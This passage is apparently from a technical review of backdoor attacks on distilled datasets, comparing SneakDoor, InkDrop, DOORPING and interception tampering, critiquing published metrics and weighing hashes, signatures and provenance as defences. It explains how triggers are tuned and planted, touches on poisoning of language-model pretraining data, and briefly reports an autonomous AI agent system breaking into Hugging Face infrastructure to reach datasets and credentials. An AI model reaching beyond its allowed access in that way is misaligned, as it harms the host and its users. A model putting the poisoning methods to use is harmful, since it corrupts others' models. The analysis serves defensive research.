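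*SNEAKDOOR* and *InkDrop* measure stealth with three scores. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on how much the pixels change. Structural similarity compares local patterns of light and dark, and equals 1 for identical pictures. The third is a version of the inception score, which uses an image classifier to measure how recognisable a picture is. Both papers count a lower inception score as stealthier, which is odd because an unaltered photograph should be easy to recognise.

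SneakDoor does well on PSNR. On CIFAR-10 with DM it scores 74 decibels, compared with 60 to 64 for the four older attacks. But the absolute values can't be right. If $e$ is the typical change in a pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, then

$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{e}.$$

Simple-trigger, which lays a white fog over the picture, scores 61 decibels. By this formula, the fog would change a typical pixel by less than a quarter of one brightness level, too little to see. Yang and colleagues probably measured the change on a scale from 0 to 1 but kept 255 in the formula, which adds 48 decibels to every score. The corrected figure for SneakDoor is about 26 decibels, or a typical change of 13 levels. This fits the limits they set for the generator on STL-10, which let any pixel change by up to about 19 levels.

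The error affects every attack equally, so it doesn't change the ranking. SneakDoor's patterns are fainter than the other triggers in the test, but "imperceptible" is too strong without a test on human viewers, which neither paper reports.

The structural similarity scores for DOORPING (0.08) and NaiveAttack (0.15) on CIFAR-10 with DM also look too low. A 2×2 trigger leaves 1,020 of an image's 1,024 pixels untouched, so the similarity should be close to 1. Either Yang and colleagues retested both attacks with much larger triggers, or the scores measure something other than the similarity between an image and its triggered copy. If the triggers were larger, SneakDoor's stealth advantage is partly over attacks that Liu and colleagues never proposed. Larger triggers would also help explain why the DOORPING results are so different.

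InkDrop scores worse on the same measures. In a test on STL-10 that added its training goals one at a time, the complete method had a structural similarity of 0.13 and a PSNR of 65 decibels, compared with about 0.8 and 73 for SneakDoor on the same dataset with DM. These numbers don't support Yang and colleagues' description of InkDrop's changes as barely visible.

All of these scores are for the test images that the attacker alters later. A customer who buys a distilled set sees the synthetic images, and the evidence that the trigger is hidden in those comes mostly from visual inspection. Liu and colleagues, who designed DOORPING, compared its synthetic images with clean ones by eye and judged the trigger completely hidden. That is plausible because synthetic images look strange anyway, but they were judging their own attack.

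### Would the triggers work without the poison?

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, computed to make a neural network give a wrong answer even though nobody poisoned its training data. Changes of 8 brightness levels or fewer are often enough when the network has no special defence, and a change computed for one network often works on another.

SneakDoor and InkDrop train their generators to produce this kind of change. Before any poison goes into the dataset, InkDrop trains its generator to fool a stand-in model, which is an ordinary network trained on the clean original data. SneakDoor trains its stand-in on a clean distilled set, then trains the generator until its patterns consistently fool the stand-in. So some of the triggers would probably fool a customer's model even if the distiller had delivered a clean set.

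A control experiment could separate the two effects. The experimenter would train one model on the poisoned distilled set and another on a clean one, and give both the same triggered images. If $A$ is the attack success rate, then

$$\text{effect of the poison}=A_{\text{poisoned set}}-A_{\text{clean set}}.$$

Suppose the patterns make the poisoned model classify 99% of cats as dogs, and the clean model 80%. The poison would account for 19 points, and the attacker could cause most of the errors without altering the training data. Some of the 80% might not even need the pattern, because the attacker deliberately picks classes that the model already confuses. The poison could also make the model mislabel unaltered cats more often, since it includes many cats labeled "dog", and distillation is bad at removing consistent label errors. The experimenter would check this by testing both models on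 unaltered cats too.

Neither paper reports this control, but SneakDoor's tests at different poisoning rates give a rough limit on how much the pattern alone contributes. With DataDAM on STL-10, success rose from 51% to 99% as the number of triggered training images increased fivefold, while the patterns at test time stayed about equally faint. The pattern alone must therefore account for at most 51 points, and the poison for at least 48. With DM, success rose only from 88% to 97%, so the pattern alone could explain almost all of it. A test with no poisoned images would have measured the pattern's effect directly, but the lowest rate that Yang and colleagues tried was one for every ten. InkDrop 's results give no such limit, because Yang and colleagues don't vary the poisoning rate there.

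InkDrop's triggers also worked on networks that the distiller hadn't used, almost always with 100% success. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the backdoor transfers well, but it could equally mean that the adversarial perturbations transfer.

DOORPING is less open to this objection. Its trigger is a four-pixel square in a corner, which gives an attacker little room to fool a clean network, especially with a single pattern that has to work on every image. Liu and colleagues' unpoisoned distilled sets scored at most 12%. That would rule out the objection if the test images had DOORPING's own trigger, but the paper doesn't specify which trigger they had.

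DOORPING's failure in one setting is better evidence. With gradient matching and one image per class on Fashion-MNIST, its success rate was 9% to 10%, and the networks classified 54% of clean images correctly. The distiller had tuned the square as usual, but the backdoor didn't get into the data and the square had no effect. DOORPING's high scores elsewhere are therefore probably due to the poison rather than the square alone.

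Liu and colleagues tested trigger squares from earlier rounds on the finished model. In one CIFAR-10 setting, a square from round 10 still succeeded 100% of the time on a model trained on the images from round 400. They conclude that the distilled images retain information about the whole series of triggers, but the model might instead have learned to react to almost any unusual square in that corner. Testing squares with random colours would show which explanation is right.

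To use SneakDoor or InkDrop, the attacker has to compute a new pattern for every picture and alter the picture before it reaches the model. Someone with that much access could also attack a clean model with adversarial perturbations. Poisoning the distilled set therefore helps such an attacker only to the extent that it makes the patterns fainter or more reliable, and neither paper measured that against a clean model.

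### A dishonest supplier of ordinary data

Comparing these attacks with a white-square trigger in full-data training would be unfair, because only the distiller would have tuned the trigger. Someone who sells an ordinary dataset can also train a stand-in network, choose easily confused classes and produce a different pattern for each image. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work that made triggers in ordinary data almost invisible using techniques from adversarial perturbations.

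None of the three attacks has a published test on the full poisoned dataset. The closest evidence is that relax-trigger worked about equally well on CIFAR-10 with and without distillation. A dishonest supplier may not need to tune anything, since a plain white patch can already succeed about 95% of the time in ordinary training, which leaves little room for a distiller to do better. Tuning mostly recovers the attack success that compression would otherwise have removed.

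An attacker who runs the distillation can hide more easily than one who supplies an ordinary training set. A supplier who patches and relabels 1% of CIFAR-10 has to deliver 500 pictures with a square in the corner, most of them with an obviously wrong label. The supplier can make the changes subtler, but the altered pictures remain in the product. A distiller can use the same 500 pictures to make the synthetic set and then delete them. The customer receives only a hundred synthetic images with plausible labels, and never sees the wrong labels that are the most obvious sign of a crude attack.

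Distillation also exposes customers to poisoning who would otherwise have no supplier to worry about, such as those who send their own clean data to someone else to distill. Checking where the raw data came from doesn't help, because the attacker adds the poison during distillation.

The distiller may also have a better idea of which type of network the customer will train. Many distilled sets work best with the type that produced them, so the customer has a reason to use the same one, and DOORPING is most reliable when they do. A seller of ordinary photographs doesn't have this clue and has to plan for any network.

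Attacks are harder for a distiller in some ways because customers can check the result. A customer can look through a hundred images one by one, and a customer who supplied the original data can train a second model on it to see whether it disagrees with the one trained on the distilled images. That comparison would use the computing time that distillation was supposed to save, and would reveal a backdoor only if the customer happened to test images with the trigger.

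## Tampering with a finished distilled set

An attacker who intercepts a distilled set and has no other data can add a backdoor that nearly always works on small convolutional networks. In published tests, this tampering lowers clean accuracy by 1 to 19 percentage points, often more than when the distiller plants the backdoor. A digital signature from the publisher would expose the change, but it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

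### Rebuilding the classes from the set

Yang, Yan and colleagues, a different team from the one behind SneakDoor and InkDrop, designed an attack for someone who intercepts a finished distilled set but has no raw data and doesn't know which distillation method the publisher used. They described it in *Poisoned Distillation* (2026), after posting an earlier version in February 2025 as *Dark Distillation*.

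The trigger has to work on real photographs, but the interceptor has only synthetic images. Liu and colleagues found that simply patching the trigger onto one of these images has very little effect.

The interceptor therefore first trains an ordinary model on the set, as any user would. Then, starting from random noise, the interceptor adjusts an image's pixels until the model classifies it as, say, a horse, and repeats this to get a few stand-ins for every class. The stand-ins needn't look real to a person as long as they resemble real images in the model's internal features. In a plot for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, such stand-ins do seem to lie close to the real images.

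Finally, the interceptor puts a solid square in the corner of each stand-in and adjusts the distilled images with two aims. A network trained on them should assign the marked stand-ins to the target class, and training should otherwise go much as before. With $S$ for the original distilled set and $\hat S$ for the altered one, the quantity to minimise is

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{backdoor}}+(1-\alpha)\,\big\|\nabla_\theta L_{S}(\theta)-\nabla_\theta L_{\hat S}(\theta)\big\|^2,$$

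averaged over the network weights $\theta$ that occur during training. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two aims. The second term is gradient matching again, with the clean distilled set in place of the real data, so the interceptor in effect distils the set a second time.

This trigger is fixed, unlike DOORPING's, and the interceptor tunes the images to work with it. For a CIFAR-10 set of ten images, the whole process took about 40 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

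It isn't clear how much the stand-ins contribute. Using 20 per class instead of five left the success rate at 100% and barely changed clean accuracy. The paper's ablation tests don't include the obvious comparison of putting the square on the distilled images themselves.

### Where it works

Yang and colleagues used five datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN) and four distillation methods: gradient matching, distribution matching (DM), trajectory matching, and DSA, which is gradient matching with random crops, flips and similar changes to the images. On the user's side, they trained six networks: the small convolutional network, AlexNet, and two sizes each of the deeper VGG and ResNet designs. Every score is an average over ten random seeds.

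The experiments don't cover every combination. DM was tested only on CIFAR-10 at 50 images per class, and trajectory matching only on CIFAR-10. MNIST and SVHN were tested only with gradient matching and the small convolutional network. The comparison of networks uses 14 distilled sets and six networks, for a total of 84 pairs. After 100 passes through the data, the attack success rate was above 95% in 56 of the 84 pairs, and in 50 of the 55 that didn't involve AlexNet or CIFAR-100.

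Results on AlexNet were erratic. On a gradient-matching set with ten CIFAR-10 images per class, the backdoor's success rate averaged 97% after 50 passes and 41% after 100. *Dark Distillation* reports a standard deviation of 41 points after 100 passes, so the backdoor must have worked in some runs and failed in others.

Some of the attack's failures on CIFAR-100 are weak evidence of resistance, because the networks had learned almost nothing, including the backdoor. With one image per class from gradient matching, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on the small convolutional network and almost never on AlexNet or the smaller ResNet. But those two networks classified only 1.3% to 1.4% of clean images correctly, where guessing gives 1%. The DSA set with ten images per class is better evidence that the attack has limits, because the attack succeeded only 42% of the time on the small convolutional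 network and between 26% and 76% across all six networks.

Weak networks can also make the attack look better than it is. On one tampered CIFAR-10 set, the attack had an 88% success rate against the smaller ResNet, whose clean accuracy was 14%. A network that gives nearly every picture the same answer could produce similar numbers, and the paper doesn't report how models trained on the untouched sets classify triggered images. The small convolutional network gives clearer evidence because it classified 36% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, too many for a network that always gives the same answer, and still assigned essentially every triggered image to the target class.

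The attack's success also depends on which network the interceptor uses. The main tests used the small convolutional network. When Yang and colleagues gave the interceptor AlexNet or a VGG network instead, average success on CIFAR-10 fell to between 18% and 77%, which they still describe as highly effective. Two of the clean reference scores listed for VGG-11 match those for other settings, so the accuracy losses there aren't reliable. The drop in success is unlikely to matter to a real attacker, who can use the small convolutional network and still reach 100% against users who train a VGG.

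### What the tampering costs

The table gives results for the small convolutional network after 100 passes, in per cent.

| Distilled set | Images per class | Clean accuracy, original set | Clean accuracy, tampered set | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 1 | 27.8 | 25.8 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 10 | 42.6 | 35.9 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, DSA | 10 | 44.2 | 34.8 | 100 |
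| CIFAR-10, trajectory matching | 10 | 51.7 | 37.8 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, DM | 50 | 54.2 | 35.3 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100, DSA | 1 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-100, DSA | 10 | 23.3 | 8.4 | 41.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient matching | 1 | 70.0 | 63.9 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient matching | 50 | 79.4 | 69.5 | 99.5 |
| MNIST, gradient matching | 1 | 88.8 | 79.5 | 100 |
| MNIST, gradient matching | 50 | 97.7 | 89.3 | 100 |
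| SVHN, gradient matching | 1 | 30.6 | 29.5 | 100 |

Yang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy "minimal", which is fair for SVHN and the smallest CIFAR-10 set but hard to defend for most of the others. On MNIST with 50 images per class, the network's error rate rises from 2.3% to 10.7%.

Larger sets usually lose more accuracy, though not always. A tampered set of 50 images per class gives about the same accuracy as a clean set with one image per class, both on MNIST (89.3% and 88.8%) and on Fashion-MNIST (69.5% and 70.0%). On CIFAR-100, the tampered DSA set with ten images per class gives lower accuracy than the clean one with a single image per class. The 19-point loss with DM on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to the method as well as the size, since DM is the only method tested on that dataset at 50 images per class. Fifty randomly chosen real CIFAR-10 photographs per class gave 43.4% in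 the standard comparison of distillation methods, so the tampered DM set may be worse than the same number of undistilled photographs.

A likely reason is that the interceptor matches gradients only over a short training run, while a model learns more from a large set when it trains for longer. On CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, the tampered set was less than 1 point behind after ten passes and nearly 7 behind after 100. The gap also widened on Fashion-MNIST with 50 images per class, but on MNIST it narrowed with longer training.

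An interceptor could lower $\alpha$ to improve accuracy and accept a weaker backdoor. In a test on the smallest CIFAR-10 set, attack success stayed high over a range of $\alpha$ values, and accuracy fell more at the higher ones. It is unknown whether the large sets allow such a favorable trade-off, or what the effect would be on sets of full-size photographs with soft labels.

### Would a user notice?

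A user who had the clean set could train on both and see the difference. Most users wouldn't have the clean set, so they would have to compare their model's accuracy with what the publisher had led them to expect.

Users could detect tampering by comparing their accuracy with the published figure if they copied the publisher's training procedure exactly. On the gradient-matching set with ten CIFAR-10 images per class, the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.4 points, so a loss of 6.7 points would stand out even in a single run. However, small departures from the procedure can hide the loss. The published accuracy for trajectory matching with ten images per class is 65.3%, but Yang and colleagues got only 51.7% from their clean set, perhaps because they trained every set in the same way. Tampering lowered accuracy by another 14 points. A user who fell that far short of the published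 figure would have good reason to suspect their own training code first.

Tampering is even harder to notice when the user trains a different network. The untouched gradient-matching set gives 42.6% accuracy with the small convolutional network and 18.5% with the smaller ResNet, so a user with an unusual network has no reference accuracy to compare against. An interceptor who controls the download page can also edit the accuracy stated there.

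Yang and colleagues show clean and tampered versions of the images side by side and argue that users would struggle to spot the changes without the originals. That is plausible, but they didn't test it on anyone.

### The same access to an ordinary dataset

An attacker who could replace the CIFAR-10 archive on a download server wouldn't need these methods, because a plain white patch already works well in ordinary training and leaves clean accuracy high. With the same access to a distilled set, the attacker would lower accuracy more but could hide the changes more easily, as a distiller can.

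Very large datasets are often exposed in another way. The publisher releases only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that some of those addresses belong to expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to serve different pictures. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned pictures. In a local simulation, altering 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, changed the model's answer for a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

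This attacker is a weaker interceptor, who controls only a small part of the data and can't change the captions. Distillation removes this attacker's opportunity, because a distilled set is small enough to publish as a single file. Carlini and colleagues describe a fixed central copy as the simplest defence, but say storage costs, privacy and copyright make it unrealistic for web-scale collections. A distilled set at least solves the storage problem, but an interceptor who gains access to the file controls all of the data.

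Attackers can contribute poisoned text to web-scale data without buying anything. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would end up in language models' training data. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, 72% of inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those pages survived filtering, which gives roughly 0.13% overall. In 2025 experiments on language models, 250 documents were enough for a backdoor. To get that many into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Publishing a distilled set as one file doesn't prevent this attack, because the poison is already in the raw data when distillation starts.

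### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel. The publisher posts the hash, and the user recomputes it after downloading the file and checks that the two match. This exposes tampering by an interceptor who can replace the file but not the posted hash. If both are on the same server, the interceptor can replace both.

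A digital signature closes that gap. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, users check the signature with a public key, and an interceptor without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for the altered set. Provenance records log where the data came from and who changed it, ideally in a signed ledger that allows additions but no edits. All three appear in *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five other security agencies.

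Hash checks work better for distilled sets than for web-scale ones. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded 3.3 million web images again after five years, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize and re-encode images, so a strict check would discard much harmless data. A distilled set stored in one fixed file avoids these false alarms unless someone converts it to another format and passes it on.

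Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that nearly all the popular download scripts didn't check them. After the researchers contacted publishers, those of six large datasets added hashes.

Hashes and signatures don't protect against a dishonest distiller. The SneakDoor paper describes an organisation that holds the original data, distils it alone and shares the result with a partner. The poison is in the set before anyone computes a hash, so the hash matches and the signature is genuine. Carlini and colleagues state that their defences assume honest publishers. In its guidance, the NSA also asks suppliers to certify that their data contain no known poison, but a dishonest distiller can certify this falsely.

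They also propose a public log of released data, so that everyone can confirm they received the same version. This would catch a distiller who gives auditors a clean set and one customer a poisoned one, but not a distiller who poisons every copy.

Holding distillers to account would require evidence about how they made the set. An auditor with the raw data, the code and the random seeds could repeat the distillation and compare the results, though this would take computing time and the comparison would have to allow for rounding differences between machines. The auditor would also need to know that the raw data were clean, because most of the tuned triggers enter through the data rather than the code.

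### Real incidents

No one appears to have publicly reported tampering with a distilled set outside a laboratory, and Yang and colleagues cite no case. For a long time, there were almost no such reports for ordinary datasets either. Carlini and colleagues searched two web-scale image collections for signs that someone had bought expired domains to poison them. The only match was a domain reseller serving advertisements.

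Deliberate poison has since turned up in ordinary training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI use against web scrapers. Some of these tools trap crawlers in endless generated pages, and another serves text and code with planted errors. The researchers found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and one page in FineWeb, a released training dataset for language models. These findings show that the material got into the data, but not that it changed any model's behavior.

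Attackers have also come close to the interceptor's position. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a major host of public models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public datasets or models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged that its models were involved.

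The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that distilled sets are safe. Few organisations seem to rely on them yet, so attackers have had little reason to target them, and a successful attack could easily have gone unnoticed.

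## Which distillation choices raise or lower the risk

The choice of distillation method, network, number of images per class and stopping time can move a backdoor's success rate from chance to nearly 100%. But the effect of a choice often reverses with a different trigger or dataset, so the published tests don't support ranking settings by safety. Some settings that weaken backdoors also leave the model too inaccurate to use.

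An honest distiller can pick settings that make a contributor's poison less likely to survive. But if the distiller is dishonest, it will avoid any setting that weakens the attack, and the customer will control only how to train on the distilled dataset.

### Images per class

Liu and colleagues ran DOORPING, whose four-pixel trigger keeps changing during distillation, with 1, 10 and 50 images per class. The table shows their attack success rates for gradient matching, followed by clean accuracy in brackets, both in per cent.

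| Dataset and network | 1 image per class | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, AlexNet | 9.8 (54.1) | 100 (75.1) | 100 (81.3) |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 9.1 (54.5) | 100 (73.4) | 100 (77.4) |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 26.8 (23.4) | 100 (36.4) | 99.0 (47.0) |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 22.5 (22.9) | 100 (30.8) | 100 (36.1) |
| STL-10, AlexNet | 17.9 (18.0) | 81.1 (31.7) | 86.1 (47.1) |
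| STL-10, small convolutional network | 18.1 (21.7) | 98.1 (33.1) | 99.8 (42.1) |
| SVHN, AlexNet | 28.4 (11.1) | 69.3 (41.9) | 97.9 (73.5) |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 11.4 (11.1) | 100 (20.3) | 100 (49.0) |

With one image per class, the attack fails in almost every setting. The CIFAR-10 scores of 23% and 27% probably don't indicate a partly working backdoor, because NaiveAttack's fixed white square scored 21% and 22% in the same settings. Networks this inaccurate tend to predict some classes more often than others, whatever the image shows.

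One image per class is still enough to hold a trigger. With the original distillation method, DOORPING succeeded at least 99.7% of the time in all eight settings at that size, and clean accuracy was between 34% and 82%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a single image made by gradient matching can't represent the varied gradients of a whole class. If they are right, the trigger disappears with that method, along with much of the useful information. A customer who bought the smallest set for safety would lose a lot of accuracy, and would be no safer if the distiller had used the original method.

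Larger distilled sets can also make a contributor's fixed trigger more effective. On SVHN with gradient matching and the small convolutional network, NaiveAttack's success rate rose from 9% at one image per class to 43% at ten and 85% at fifty. With the original distillation method, it rose from 61% to 71% and then 91%. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, however, the success rate with the same network stayed close to chance at both 10 and 50 images per class. In the kernel tests, a small square trigger also worked better with 50 images per class than with 10.

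The success of the newer tuned triggers depends less on the size of the distilled set. In *SNEAKDOOR*, Yang and colleagues cut the distilled STL-10 set from 50 images per class to 10. With plain distribution matching (DM), clean accuracy fell from 60% to 43%, while attack success fell only from 97% to 87%. With IDM, an improved form of distribution matching, attack success stayed at 98% and clean accuracy fell from 66% to 60%. *InkDrop* reports success rates between 93% and 100% at 10, 20 and 50 images per class, with no clear trend. If that test used about 30 images, as the scores suggest, the rates differ by only one or two images.

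Tampering with an intercepted distilled set usually reduces accuracy more when the set is larger, so a small set can be easier to alter without a noticeable loss.

### Distillation method

Yang and colleagues ran the only broad comparison of distillation methods, testing five attacks against four methods at 50 images per class. The table gives DOORPING's success rate in per cent on three datasets. AlexNetBN is AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals for each batch of images. Yang and colleagues used the same network for distilling the data and for training on the result.

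| Dataset and network | DM | Gradient matching | IDM | DataDAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 98.8 | 100 | 16.5 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNetBN | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| STL-10, small convolutional network | 14.9 | 22.7 | 31.4 | 100 |
| STL-10, AlexNetBN | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 100 | 70.3 | 6.1 | 100 |
| SVHN, AlexNetBN | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

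IDM seems much safer than DM on CIFAR-10 with the small convolutional network, but the advantage doesn't carry over to other datasets. Poor learning can't explain the CIFAR-10 result, because the IDM set also gave the highest clean accuracy of the four, 65.4%. On Fashion-MNIST, DOORPING succeeded 99.8% of the time with IDM and 9.3% with DM.

Switching to AlexNetBN removed IDM's advantage on every dataset in the table. After the switch, DOORPING's clean accuracy with IDM was 8 to 12 points below NaiveAttack's on the four ten-class datasets, for example 63.9% compared with 73.9% on CIFAR-10. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice that loss.

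The distillation methods rank differently again with other triggers. On CIFAR-10 with the small convolutional network, relax-trigger, which is optimised before distillation begins, succeeded 52% of the time with IDM and 100% with the other three methods. SneakDoor succeeded at least 97% of the time with all four. But when the distiller added only one triggered image for every ten clean ones, SneakDoor did worst with DataDAM, although DOORPING always succeeded with that method.

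On the ten-class datasets with the small convolutional network, the success rate of the fixed white square attack stayed as close to chance with gradient matching as with the three distribution-matching methods. An honest distiller would therefore gain little protection against this attack by switching among these methods.

The scores may also depend on luck. Yang and colleagues average each score over five random seeds, but the results barely differ between seeds. SneakDoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 with DM has a standard deviation of 0.00 points, so all five models must have made essentially the same number of errors on the triggered images. That would be a strange coincidence if each model was trained on a separate distilled set. If all five were trained on the same set, a single bad distillation run could explain a failure such as DOORPING's 16.5% with IDM. Liu and colleagues repeated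 each experiment ten times, and the standard deviation of DOORPING's success rate reached 18 points in one of their main settings.

### The network that distils

Changing from the small convolutional network to AlexNetBN made DOORPING more reliable but reduced the risk from relax-trigger. With DM on CIFAR-10, relax-trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 70%, while clean accuracy rose from 57% to 60%. With IDM on STL-10, its success rate fell from 95% to 67%, and clean accuracy also rose.

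With DM, the change of network raised the success of Simple-trigger, the white layer over the whole image, from 18% to 95% on Fashion-MNIST but lowered it from 59% to 18% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by about 6 points on Fashion-MNIST and hardly changed on CIFAR-10. A contributor who plants a fixed trigger before distillation can't know which outcome to expect, because someone else picks the network later.

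Liu and colleagues warn that neither the original method nor gradient matching can use a distilling network with batch normalisation. Yang and colleagues' results for AlexNetBN with gradient matching fit that warning. The CIFAR-10 set from the SneakDoor test gave 22% clean accuracy, and the attack succeeded 0.3% of the time. On SVHN the attack succeeded 98% of the time, but the network classified only 11% of clean digits correctly. Because these networks are so inaccurate, their attack success rates are weak evidence about backdoors, as is DOORPING's 0% in the table.

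### The network that trains on the result

The customer can choose which network to train on the distilled data, even when the distiller is dishonest. Liu and colleagues distilled data with AlexNet or the small convolutional network, then trained each of the other networks, including the deeper VGG-11, on the result. The table shows DOORPING's success on gradient-matched sets with ten images per class, with clean accuracy in brackets.

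| Distilled with → trained on | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional → AlexNet | 100 (71.6) | 100 (30.1) | 100 (31.2) | 100 (44.6) |
| Small convolutional → VGG-11 | 100 (75.9) | 100 (28.7) | 100 (28.1) | 100 (38.0) |
| AlexNet → small convolutional | 23.5 (68.1) | 10.8 (28.7) | 1.7 (30.8) | 32.1 (18.0) |
| AlexNet → VGG-11 | 34.9 (74.4) | 100 (31.2) | 100 (30.6) | 100 (47.7) |

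A trigger distilled with the small convolutional network carried over perfectly to both other networks, but the small network mostly resisted triggers distilled with AlexNet. This is a real reduction in risk, because the small network lost only 2 to 5 points of clean accuracy compared with training on a set distilled for it. However, VGG-11 gave no such protection on three of the four datasets, and a customer cannot know in advance which network will resist.

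With the original method, models performed poorly when distillation and training used different networks. Clean accuracy was between 9% and 34% in all sixteen combinations of dataset and network, compared with 37% to 87% when both steps used the same network. The attack usually failed too. For example, VGG-11 trained on a CIFAR-10 set distilled with the small convolutional network had 10.4% clean accuracy. Its attack success averaged 20% with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what two runs at 100% and eight at 0% would give. Networks that assign every picture to one class would produce those numbers without any backdoor.

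Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method stores: the original method stores information for one specific network, while gradient matching captures the data itself. This explains the accuracy results well, but not why the small convolutional network learned the clean task from AlexNet's gradient-matched images while usually missing the trigger.

Yang and colleagues tested SneakDoor in the same way on CIFAR-10. They distilled the data with the small convolutional network, then trained VGG-11, AlexNetBN and ResNet-18 on the result. The attack's success rate was 94% to 97% with DM and 86% to 93% with DataDAM. With IDM, it fell from 97.5% on the original network to between 54% and 77% on the new ones, although the new networks were at least as accurate on clean images. When they distilled with AlexNetBN instead, the success rate on other networks was 93% to 95% with IDM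 and 46% to 73% with DataDAM.

SneakDoor also transferred less well with gradient matching. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the distilled sets that gradient matching produces, but one of their own results counts against that explanation. On STL-10, VGG-11 reached almost the same clean accuracy as the small convolutional network (56.4% versus 56.5%), yet attack success fell from 99.8% on the small network to 79.0% on VGG-11.

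A customer can therefore weaken some attacks by training a different network from the distiller's, and with gradient matching or distribution matching this doesn't always reduce accuracy much. But it can't replace a check for backdoors, because changing the network never brought the attack success rate below 96% in the InkDrop tests. Part of that success may come from patterns that would also fool a clean model.

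### Longer runs and more raw data

Liu and colleagues varied the length of distillation from 10 to 400 rounds with the original method and from 200 to 1,000 with gradient matching. Attack success and clean accuracy generally rose together and then levelled off, although some attacks scored about the same throughout. Stopping early could weaken a backdoor, but mainly because the distilled images would still contain little information of any kind. The exception was NaiveAttack with gradient matching on CIFAR-10, where attack success stayed at chance while clean accuracy improved, so an honest distiller would have no reason to stop early.

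The amount of raw data could affect a backdoor's success more than it affected clean accuracy. Using gradient matching and AlexNet, Liu and colleagues increased the share of STL-10 used for distillation from a fifth to the whole dataset. Clean accuracy rose only from 30.5% to 31.9%, but DOORPING's success rate went from low at the smallest share to above 81% once they used more than 40% of the data. On SVHN with the small convolutional network, DOORPING succeeded 100% of the time at every size.

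The number of triggered images may explain both results, since it shrinks with the dataset at a fixed poisoning rate. STL-10 normally has 5,000 labelled training images. A fifth of them is 1,000, and poisoning 1% of those gives only 10 triggered images. The same fractions of SVHN's 73,257 training images give 147.

Keeping the number of triggered images fixed while adding clean ones would distinguish between the two explanations. It would also test the earlier prediction that a large clean dataset dilutes a contributor's poison. For now, distilling from less data can't count as a defence. It reduces the number of poisoned images in these experiments only because the setup fixed the share of images the attacker poisoned. If all of a contributor's images ended up in the smaller sample, they would make up a larger share than before.

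### More poison and larger triggers

Poisoning more of the data usually makes any attack more successful, but an attack with a fixed trigger can require more poisoned images than a contributor could plausibly supply. With the original distillation method on STL-10, NaiveAttack's success rate stayed between 14% and 18% as the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 5%. It started climbing at a 10% poisoning rate and reached 99% when half of the images had the trigger.

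SneakDoor needs much less poison. In the STL-10 tests, Yang and colleagues added one triggered image for every ten, four or two clean ones in the target class. At one for every four, the attack succeeded 90% of the time with DM, 86% with both IDM and gradient matching, and 78% with DataDAM. Raising the rate from the lowest to the highest lowered clean accuracy by at most about 2 points, so the model's owner would see little sign of the extra poison.

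A larger trigger square also tends to work better, though how much depends on the distillation method. On Fashion-MNIST with the original method and the small convolutional network, NaiveAttack's success rose from 13% with a 2×2 square to 22% with 3×3 and 56% with 4×4, while clean accuracy stayed at about 80%. With gradient matching, success stayed between 8% and 11% across the same sizes. On SVHN with gradient matching, the larger squares raised success from 43% to 77%, but the network was never more than 23% accurate.

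There is only weak evidence that larger triggers lower clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues calculated 32 correlations between trigger size and accuracy, of which 23 were negative, with an average of −0.37, but each correlation uses only three trigger sizes. Chung and colleagues didn't find this effect with kernel distillation.

### Where the published tables disagree

*SNEAKDOOR* repeated some of the 2023 experiments with gradient matching, the small convolutional network and 50 images per class. Several of its results differ widely from the 2023 ones, though they should be similar. The table gives attack success in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

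| Attack and dataset | Liu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DOORPING, CIFAR-10 | 100 (36.1) | 100 (56.6) |
| DOORPING, STL-10 | 99.8 (42.1) | 22.7 (59.8) |
| DOORPING, SVHN | 100 (49.0) | 70.3 (58.3) |
| NaiveAttack, CIFAR-10 | 11.7 (38.0) | 10.2 (55.2) |
| NaiveAttack, STL-10 | 10.6 (41.3) | 9.0 (58.3) |
| NaiveAttack, SVHN | 85.1 (48.0) | 11.5 (69.9) |

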